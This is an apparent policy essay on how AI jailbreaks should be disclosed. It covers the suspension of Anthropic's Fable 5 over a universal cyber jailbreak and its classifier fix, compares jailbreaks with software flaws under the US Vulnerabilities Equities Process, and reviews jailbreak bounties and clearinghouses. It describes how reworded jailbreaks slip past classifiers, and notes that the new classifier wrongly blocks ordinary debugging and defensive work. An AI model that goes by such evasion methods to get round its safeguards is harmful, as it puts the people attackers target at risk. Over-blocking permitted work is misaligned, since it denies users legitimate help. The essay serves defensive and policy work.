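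Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In a statement quoted by ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company argued that if the government applied that standard to everyone, new releases of the most advanced models would essentially stop. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

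Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is the only outside expert Axios named as having read Amazon's report. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic gave her the report, but her assessment is still better evidence than anonymous descriptions of it.

The accounts are partly compatible. The jailbreak may have been minor, as Anthropic said, but the government may still have been right to want a faster response while it couldn't tell how serious the jailbreak was. Officials had to act on a technical report in less than a day, with no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity.

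### What the new classifier did

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It adds that the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success if one attempt in 100 gets through, and about a 10% chance if one in 1,000 does. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the blocked ones would give Anthropic many chances to notice the attacker.

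Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The company lists debugging as a benign task, so the fix blocks some of the work that the safeguards were supposed to allow. According to CyberScoop, security professionals were already complaining that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive tasks.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which makes false alarms less annoying. But the fix looks odd, because Opus 4.8 found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, as did GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker blocked on Fable 5 could probably have got the same help from another model, so this jailbreak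 had little value even before the fix.

These findings, like the 99% figure, come from Anthropic, which had an incentive to show that the jailbreak was harmless. Amazon or the government could fairly easily check the claim about weaker models, and neither seems to have disputed it publicly. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, even though the government had just treated the safeguards as a national security problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

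The episode is weak evidence of how long a classifier update takes. The 18 days from the order to its removal included negotiations with the government as well as technical work, and Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready. Anthropic also had unusual resources, having doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. A smaller developer, or one under less pressure, might take longer.

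### Blocking a technique and removing a bug

A good software patch removes the mistake that an exploit depends on. Rewriting the exploit doesn't help attackers, because the program no longer does what they need. Vendors sometimes miss part of the mistake, but they can at least see in the code what they have changed.

A classifier update doesn't change the model's abilities. Fable 5 can still find difficult flaws, and the classifier is meant to detect people who ask it to. An attacker whose request goes undetected gets the full ability back. To account for this, Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it exploits a basic capability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

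The claim of over 99% covers only the technique Amazon reported. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of requests that use that technique but 80% of those that use a reworked version. Reworking the technique then raises the attacker's success rate from 1% to 20%, even though the published figure is still accurate. Anthropic gave no figure for variants, so we don't know how well Fable 5's new classifier would do against them.

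A developer can prepare for variants of a reported jailbreak by rewriting it in many ways, perhaps with the help of another AI model, and training the classifier on the results. In this way, a few examples might be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope. But the developer has to keep some kinds of variant out of the training and test the classifier on those. Otherwise the test will only show how well the classifier remembers its training, and attackers may use kinds of variant it hasn't seen.

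Even a test on held-out variants has limits, because the developer and the attacker may vary a jailbreak in different ways. Tests by outsiders are more convincing, and Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government so that it can test them independently. The most useful result would be the success rate of skilled people who know about the fix and have a week to get around it. Unlike a software vendor, who can sometimes say that a flaw is gone, a model's developer can report only how much effort it took to get past the latest classifier.

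A broader classifier catches more variants of a jailbreak but also more legitimate requests, so the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept. The repair for a software exploit usually has little effect on ordinary customers, so the vendor has no reason to make it narrow. An AI developer might reasonably accept thousands of false alarms to stop one variant of a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, but even a few hundred may be too many for a jailbreak that finds flaws any scanner could find. The government had shut down Fable 5 over a jailbreak of the second kind, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to make the new classifier broad anyway.

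### Copies that nobody can recall

The new classifier protects Fable 5 because only Anthropic and its cloud partners have copies of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifier, which is a worse version of the unpatched-machine problem.

Organisations that leave a server unpatched have usually overlooked it or haven't found the time. Most of them want the fix, and in the Qualys records the number of open flaws falls week by week to a persistent 9%. If the developer of an open-weight model publishes a safer version, honest users may switch to it, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

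The government can't help much either. *Investor and Informant* points out that no government order can withdraw an open-weight model once its developer has released it under a permissive licence. Fable 5 was offline within five hours of the government's letter. Within a day of the controls, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, which anyone may download and use anywhere, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2.7-Code on similar terms. If a researcher had then reported a dangerous jailbreak of GLM-5.2, no company could have withdrawn the model on the government's orders.

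Some users of open-weight models do get fixes. Many people rent access from a company that runs the model on its own servers, and that company can add or update a classifier, as Anthropic does, and can also keep records and ban accounts. These measures protect against people who lack the skill or money to run the model themselves, who may make up a large share of petty criminals, but not against an intelligence service.

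The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to deal with dangerous abilities before release, while the developer of a hosted model can do so at any time. The open-weight developer can test the model for these abilities, remove what it can, or keep the strongest version on its own servers. If it misses something, the danger falls only as the model ages, because defenders repair the software flaws the model can find and better models make it less useful. Chemical and biological knowledge doesn't go out of date in the same way, so the danger from it may not fall even then.

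## When a government keeps a flaw secret

A vendor can't start fixing a flaw until someone tells it the flaw exists. A government that finds or buys a zero-day may decide to keep it secret so that it can use it. The United States has a written procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA) may want to break into foreign computers through a flaw that also leaves other agencies' computers open to attack.

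### How the American process works

In November 2017, the Trump administration published the rules for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) reported that this was the government's first public explanation of how it made that choice. Demands for openness had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

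A review begins when an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that isn't publicly known. The agency reports it to the NSA, which runs the secretariat and informs the other members. These include the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. If they can't agree, the decision goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can decide by majority vote.

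The members weigh four kinds of interest:

- defence, including how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch
- intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether the agencies have another way to get the same result
- business, mainly the damage to relations with companies if they learned that the government had kept the flaw secret
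- relations with other countries

The default is to tell the vendor, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also compromise, for example by warning only some organisations. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

The main exception covers flaws that a foreign government or a company shares on condition that the United States doesn't disclose them. This exception could be large because the government buys zero-days as well as finding its own, as EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* explains. Brokers who want to sell the same exploit to other customers have good reason to insist on secrecy.

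The secretariat has to write an annual report with an unclassified summary. Outside experts have asked for more information, including how many zero-days the government finds, how many it discloses and how long it keeps them secret before disclosure. None of these figures would reveal how an agency found a particular flaw.

### How many flaws the government keeps

The NSA has said it discloses about nine in ten of the flaws it finds. A presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues put the share at over 91% since 2014. Techdirt's *Why The NSA's Vulnerability Equities Process Is A Joke* (2016) reported that former personnel doubted the claim.

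Even if the figure is accurate, it may be misleading. Lincoln Daily News reported in 2015 that the NSA often used flaws before disclosing them. An agency could exploit a flaw for three years, tell the vendor once the flaw was no longer useful, and still count it as disclosed. The remaining 9% could also include most of the important flaws, since an agency would most want to keep those.

We can't work out the size of the stockpile from the percentage either. If the government reviews 100 flaws a year and keeps nine, and each lasts 6.9 years, RAND's average, the stockpile will settle at about 62. If it reviews 1,000 a year and keeps the same share, the stockpile will be ten times as large.

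Spending gives another rough estimate of the stockpile's size. EPIC cites a Washington Post report that the NSA spent $25 million on zero-days in 2013. That would buy 250 exploits at $100,000 each, or 25 at $1 million each. These calculations are consistent with a stockpile of dozens or hundreds of exploits, but don't narrow the range further.

### EternalBlue

The best-known case of this kind of secrecy is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows. The agency kept the underlying flaw secret for years, and a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue, so somebody had probably warned Microsoft.

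In May, ransomware called WannaCry used the exploit to spread between unpatched computers around the world. NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data, followed in June. Flashpoint (2017) singled out both for how destructive they were and how they spread.

Critics of government secrecy see EternalBlue as proof that an agency can't keep such a weapon safe. If the NSA had told Microsoft when it found the flaw, people would have had years to install the patch instead of two months. Criminals would also have had to build their own exploit rather than copy the NSA's.

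Defenders of secrecy can point out that a patch was already available when WannaCry appeared. The victims hadn't installed it, and many computer owners would have been just as slow after an earlier disclosure. The NSA had meanwhile used the flaw to gather intelligence for years, though nobody outside the government can say how valuable that intelligence was.

Both sides have a point, but the critics have the stronger argument. Slow patching explains why the attacks spread so far, but it is also a reason to start patching sooner. The studies of rediscovery also leave out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue. Theft is especially dangerous because one thief can take many exploits at once. If a stockpile of 62 exploits has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of losing it within ten years is about 18%. A board that considers flaws one at a time could easily overlook this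 risk.

The agency doesn't keep every flaw secret. In 2020, it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw, and commentators praised it for a cultural shift towards defence. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* was less favourable. A single disclosure reveals little about the flaws an agency has decided to keep secret.

A stolen jailbreak would probably cause less lasting damage than EternalBlue did, because the developer of a hosted model wouldn't have to wait for millions of owners to install a fix. But the developer couldn't take back any exploits or instructions that attackers had already obtained from the model.

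### China's reporting rule

The VEP covers flaws that the government already knows about. China's government also collects reports of flaws from companies. Since September 2021, it has required companies that supply network products in China to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them.

This gives the ministry a long head start on the public. Vendors took a median of 75 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2025. At that pace, if a vendor told the ministry about a flaw after two days, officials would have more than ten weeks before the patch came out. They could use that time to protect Chinese networks, or an intelligence service could use it to attack foreign ones.

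Techdirt describes an argument that American agencies would be at a disadvantage if they had to put the public first while unfriendly states did not. The concern is reasonable, but disclosure can also hurt those states. If a Chinese agency has the same exploit as the NSA, a patch takes it away from both.

### When AI finds thousands of flaws

In 2014, Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House, defended keeping some flaws secret. He wrote in a post, quoted in eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?*, that disclosing a flaw could mean losing the chance to stop a terrorist attack or a theft of intellectual property, or to discover even more dangerous flaws that adversaries were using.

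Twelve years later, in *After the Flood* (2026), Daniel and the researcher Jason Healey argue that the United States needs to change its process for keeping flaws for offensive operations because of the flood of flaws found by AI.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for defensive work, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. That is about 32,000 a month. If American agencies found flaws at the same rate and only 1% needed review, a board that meets monthly would have more than 300 cases at each meeting.

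AI also strengthens the case for disclosure, at least for flaws that AI can find. If the NSA finds a flaw by running a model on widely used software, another country with a similar model may well find it too. Replacement exploits are also getting cheaper. Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. An agency that can replace an exploit so easily loses little by disclosing the flaw.

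However, disclosure protects people only if someone fixes the flaw. The Atlantic Council reported in June that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and that the projects had patched 97 of them, about 6%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so that share should rise. Still, if a government sent thousands more reports to the volunteers who maintain these projects, they could take longer to fix the most dangerous flaws.

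### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

The US government is responding to the flood of AI-discovered flaws with a clearinghouse. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, check them, and decide which to fix first.

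The White House announced the result, a programme called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It had not yet said which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA and the Treasury later launched the software. It checks incoming reports, removes duplicates, and passes suitable ones to CISA's existing disclosure system, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains.

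Critics mostly doubt that the programme addresses the right problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the programme "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more repairs than they could finish. Federal agencies were missing deadlines to fix vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited, and better coordination doesn't give them more engineers.

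Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide which flaws to fix first. That help could be very useful if most flaws don't matter. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, CISA's Jay Gazlay said in October that people could safely ignore most flaws. He also said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

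A database of that size would be a tempting target. Tyler Fordham of the technology firm Dark Wolf raised this objection in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, and EternalBlue shows why it is serious. A thief who copied the database before vendors had patched the flaws would have a stockpile already sorted by severity.

The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, but it doesn't mention the VEP or say whether an agency may exploit a submitted flaw before the vendor fixes it. Companies, unlike vendors in China, can choose whether to share their findings, and they may decide not to if they suspect the NSA will use them.

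### Applying the same test to a jailbreak

A government that found a universal jailbreak for a hosted model could weigh the same interests as it would for a software flaw, but it would often reach different conclusions.

It is harder to identify who is at risk from a jailbreak than from a software flaw. A Windows flaw endangers people who use Windows, and the government can estimate how many there are. But a model's safeguards mostly protect people who don't use the model, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with its help, so the number of users is a poor guide to the danger. A jailbreak for a model with only a thousand users could still do enormous harm if one of them used it to attack a power grid.

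An agency that keeps a Windows flaw secret can quietly add defences to its own computers, but it has no similar defence against everything that a jailbroken model might help someone do.

Rivals will probably find a jailbreak, though not necessarily the same one. CNAS reported that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Other skilled teams could presumably do something similar.

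Whether disclosure would then help depends on how many jailbreaks there are. Ablon makes this argument about software in the joint presentation. If flaws are plentiful, disclosing one protects people only modestly, because attackers can use another. If flaws are scarce and hard to find, a rival is unlikely to have the same one. Jailbreaks may be both plentiful and, for experts, fairly easy to find.

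Suppose a model has 100 possible jailbreaks, and a rival knows five of them at random. If the government discloses one and the developer blocks only that one, the rival has a 5% chance of losing any of its five. If the developer can use the report to block a class of 40 jailbreaks, the rival loses two of its five on average, but the chance that it loses all five is less than 1%. Disclosure is worth much more when the developer can make a broad fix, though even then the rival will probably have a working jailbreak left.

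A jailbreak usually has less intelligence value than an exploit, because it gives a spy a more useful tool but no direct access to anyone's secrets. The agency must also ask whether it can get the same help another way, and often it can.

A company can repair a hosted model quickly, which strongly favours disclosing a jailbreak. VEP members have to consider how many people would install a software patch and how soon. They could skip that question for a hosted model, although the fix might not cover a reworded jailbreak or another company's model.

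The decision would also have to be faster. Under the VEP, a disputed flaw could wait a week for agencies to respond and then up to a month for the board to meet. A jailbreak that lasts only two or three months might have lost much of its useful life by then. If criminals already had it, a month's delay would be hard to justify.

### The case for keeping a jailbreak

An agency might want to watch an adversary who is using the jailbreak. This is similar to Daniel's argument that keeping one flaw secret can help uncover others. GTG-1002's requests to Claude contained the names of its targets and details of its intrusions, which any intelligence service that opposed the group would want to see. If the developer blocked the jailbreak immediately, the group might move to another model where nobody was watching.

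An agency that wants to watch a group using a jailbreak would normally need the developer's help, because the developer has the group's requests. Once the developer knows about the jailbreak, it can block it for everyone else and leave it working for the watched account. A software vendor can't easily send a patch to every customer except one surveillance target. The agency therefore gets most of the benefit without hiding the jailbreak from the developer. However, the group can still harm its targets, and the longer the agency watches, the more help the group gets from the model.

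Access to foreign models is another possible reason. The NSA can't expect a Chinese developer to give it a version with fewer safeguards, but if the model is open-weight, the agency can download it and remove the safeguards itself. If the model is hosted in China, the agency would have to send its requests to servers that a Chinese company controls, which could reveal what the agency was trying to do and whom it planned to attack. A jailbreak for such a model would be useful mainly for work that the agency didn't mind China seeing, such as testing what the model could do.

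An agency might also want to use a domestic model for work that its developer won't allow. The developer could notice a jailbreak used on its own servers. But if it had installed the model on a secure government network, the agency could use the jailbreak there without exposing it. This is probably the strongest reason for a government to keep a jailbreak secret. However, the agency would be secretly breaking the terms of a company whose cooperation it needed.

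### The case against

A state usually doesn't need to jailbreak its own country's models because it can ask for access. Mythos 5 already has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and the June order set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. That access comes with limits on use and disclosure, so it may not cover every operation an agency wants to run, but the agency can negotiate those limits.

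If officials used early access to collect jailbreaks and hid them from the developer, other companies could refuse to take part. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The government would therefore be risking the arrangement for jailbreaks that the next classifier update might block.

The agency would also get the benefits while other people took the risk. This is also true of software flaws, such as the one WannaCry exploited, but WannaCry's victims could have installed a patch. The victims of a jailbreak have no patch to install, and may not know that a government could have had the jailbreak blocked.

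These considerations suggest that governments should have a stronger presumption of disclosure for jailbreaks than for software flaws, at least when a domestic company hosts the model. Exceptions would be rare. Even an agency that wanted to watch an attacker would usually do better to tell the developer first.

### What governments do with the jailbreaks they have

Governments do find jailbreaks. According to CNAS, AISI developed one for Fable 5 within hours that worked in single exchanges, then extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carried out as an agent. Anthropic says the US government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. These tests were meant to help the developer, and AISI's team reports what it finds.

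The Geek's *Власти США требуют от Anthropic закрыть все способы обхода ограничений Fable 5*, relaying a report in Wired, said that American officials refused to argue about the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak because the NSA had confirmed that the safeguards could be bypassed. Early in the dispute, Anthropic had complained that the government gave it only verbal evidence. Officials may therefore have briefly known more about the jailbreak than the company that had to fix it. There is no sign that they withheld the details in order to use the jailbreak, but the delay had some of the same effect.

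No government appears to have said publicly that it keeps jailbreaks for its own operations. An agency with a secret stockpile would probably stay silent too, so this is weak evidence that none exists. No government appears to have published a procedure for deciding whether to keep jailbreaks either, though the VEP might apply. Its charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", but the US government wrote it five years before ChatGPT was released, and a jailbreak may not count as such a flaw.

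CNAS proposes that the NSA and CAISI set up a permanent process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity, and decide how to disclose it. This would have helped with Fable 5. It would also give the NSA an early look at every reported jailbreak, so the process would need a rule about whether the agency could use them.

Anthropic has already promised to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it identifies and notify the appropriate government officials. It has also promised to send them its threat reports before publication, take part in the clearinghouse, and give selected agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The Geek reported that, while Fable 5 was still offline, officials had said the company should constantly test its most advanced models for jailbreaks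 and report any it finds to regulators.

Anthropic's list doesn't include a promise by the government to report jailbreaks to the company, and a US agency that found one in Claude would have no published deadline for doing so. Anthropic would presumably be fixing any jailbreak it reported to the government, but the same method might still work on models from OpenAI, xAI or a Chinese developer. Without a rule on passing such reports to other affected companies, the government could accumulate working jailbreaks without intending to.

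## Rewarding people who report jailbreaks

Many people who find jailbreaks work neither for a government nor for the model's developer. They can report a jailbreak, publish it, sell it or use it. Software companies have long tried to make reporting the most attractive choice, and a few AI developers now do the same.

### What a finder gets for waiting

In coordinated disclosure, the finder stays quiet about a flaw while the vendor prepares a fix, and in return gets a deadline, public credit, some legal protection and sometimes money.

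The publication deadline stops a vendor from ignoring a report indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a traditional arrangement in which researchers waited a few months before publishing and could privately warn others affected by the flaw. Publishing then brought credit, which can lead to paid work. Publishing can also attract other buyers. Toropov's public reports helped convince Hacking Team that he was competent.

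Legal protection matters because testing a product without permission can break its terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because developers forbid users to probe for harmful answers and often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, lists general safe harbour for a programme that Anthropic has since closed, but the listing's AI safe harbour field is blank. The blank field is weak evidence that jailbreak research was unprotected, but a cautious researcher would want it filled in.

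Vendors rarely match the best prices elsewhere. Apple's top bounty of $2 million is well below the $7 million that Crowdfense advertised for an iPhone exploit, and Miller got $50,000 from a government for a Linux exploit when bounty programmes were paying $10,000 at most. Finders who choose bounties mostly do so because they don't need an introduction, can usually talk about the work afterwards, and don't have to wonder whom the buyer will attack. Some finders, such as Toropov, have still sold privately.

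### The programmes that pay

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that gave people any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous information about biology.

In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got its model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but reduced the test to five biology questions, which the prompt had to get the model to answer without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

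Anthropic's top reward has also risen, from $15,000 in an early bounty to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and $35,000 in the current *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to the company's latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic sets each payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

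After the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, the company opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. The channel pays nothing, but its terms are much looser.

| Channel | Who can use it | Top reward | What the finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No prompts, answers or findings |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without consent |
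| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | None | The findings, once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |

People who use the cyber channel are also free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biology differently because it faced more outside pressure over cyber, not because the risks differ. They may be right, but there is also a practical reason to guard biology more closely. Software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide the general jailbreak method once the jailbreak is fixed.

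The companies publish little about the results of their bounties. Anthropic said that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. OpenAI cites its internal and external jailbreak testing programme as evidence that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In these statements, neither company says how many jailbreaks outsiders reported or how long it took to fix them. A bounty that finds nothing can also give false reassurance. CNAS reported that AISI developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, although the jailbreak may not have met Anthropic's definition of universal.

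### The companies that don't

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Those programmes cover conventional security problems, such as getting into another user's account.

Google doesn't think reward programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, including a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. The form warned that completing it did not guarantee any action. Neither tool had a place to describe a method that works on many different requests.

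Tests by Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, help show where Google is right. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

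| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If Google paid $50,000 for each of the 249, it would owe more than $12 million for recombinations of public techniques. Paying per jailbreak makes little sense until a developer has dealt with the easy ones. Google could still accept reports without paying for them. An inbox that somebody reads would cost very little, and FAR.AI says that other developers already defend against the techniques it used, so at least some of the fixes can't require many years of research.

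People these companies turn away have other outlets. Many publish their jailbreaks on X. Others can compete in jailbreaking challenges run by Gray Swan (2026), a testing company with a community of more than 23,000 participants. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

### Is the money enough?

OpenAI's $50,000 reward is less than 1% of what Crowdfense advertised for an iPhone exploit, but the comparison is unfair to OpenAI because an iPhone exploit gives direct access to the victim's phone and takes far longer to build. None of the brokers' advertised offers described earlier was for a jailbreak, and criminals can rent a jailbroken chatbot for $12.99 a month.

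The reward can look very generous when measured by the hour. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI was offering $25,000 for one that month, which works out to more than $4,000 an hour for a team that fast. But AISI's jailbreak might not have qualified for the bounty, because OpenAI wanted a single prompt that worked on all five biology questions.

Most participants can expect much less, because many will find nothing and OpenAI promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. Someone who spends 60 hours on a one-in-ten chance of $25,000 earns about $42 an hour on average. If one of Fable 5's testers had succeeded and received Anthropic's top reward, the group would have averaged less than $35 an hour. A skilled security consultant could probably earn more elsewhere.

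FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 looking for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't find one. Finding one with the same methods would probably cost more than that, but how much more is unknown. A reward of $50,000 might cover the cost several times over, or it might not cover it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote a few days later that somebody had found a universal jailbreak for that model, so at least one person had thought the search worthwhile.

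At the other extreme, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, with ingredients a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. The rewards are therefore largest for the models that are hardest to break, and the developers of the two easiest pay nothing for reports.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reason to want a jailbreak kept quiet until it is fixed, because anyone who reads a working one on X can use it immediately. Industry bodies are cautious even about research that contains no working attack. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several leading developers, explains in *AI-Cyber Workstream* that publications on AI and cyber threats can create security risks of their own, so experts review everything before release.

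Even after a fix, the new classifier may miss a reworded version of the jailbreak, and the original may still work on other companies' models, so a developer can reasonably ask for a longer delay before disclosure than a software vendor would. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for a delay, but object that the current agreements have no end date and hide how often safeguards fail.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on the forum Hacker News criticised the terms, and one who was interested in this kind of work thought the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments can't show how many skilled people stay away because of such terms.

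Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers stay silent to avoid legal liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could be used to sue it for negligence, so a developer might prefer not to acknowledge a report. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away from the bill after public criticism. This shows that the company worries about liability, but not that anyone has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

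### One report to seven companies

CERT/CC, the coordination centre for software flaws, tried coordinated disclosure with jailbreaks in 2025. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists when the centre contacted seven of the companies.

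Five companies heard about the jailbreaks on 6 March, 50 days before the centre published its notice on 25 April. Meta had 38 days' warning and X had 17. The centre recorded a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. According to the notice, various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but it doesn't name them, and it lists the status of the six companies other than DeepSeek as unknown.

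The centre could give every company the same information and choose a publication date, but it could not make them answer. They may have had little incentive to answer, since the centre considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own. A serious jailbreak might get a better response, but it would be much harder to publish on a fixed date if some companies had not yet blocked it.

### The clearinghouse proposal

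Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent organisation that would do this work for jailbreaks. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the organisation would check it, with help from specialists if the model's answers concerned weapons, and rate its severity on a common scale. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix it.

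After that period, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a bounty from a fund the developers paid into. This clearinghouse would be separate from the US government's, which handles software flaws.

Under the present bounties, the company that pays for a jailbreak also decides how serious it is. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has an incentive to understate the severity of a successful one. The proposal would have the clearinghouse rate jailbreaks instead. But developers would still provide the money, so the clearinghouse would need protection against funders who disliked its ratings.

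The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it attractive to thieves. Stolen jailbreaks would be most useful before developers fixed them, so the clearinghouse would have to keep as few unresolved reports as possible. That depends on how quickly developers respond, and CERT/CC's experience in 2025 was not encouraging.

Part of the system for sharing jailbreak reports already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's process. Developers can still choose whether to cooperate. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an arrangement for sharing information about threats. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is SpaceXAI, which makes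 Grok, the model that FAR.AI found easiest to break. A warning shared only through the Forum would not reach these developers.

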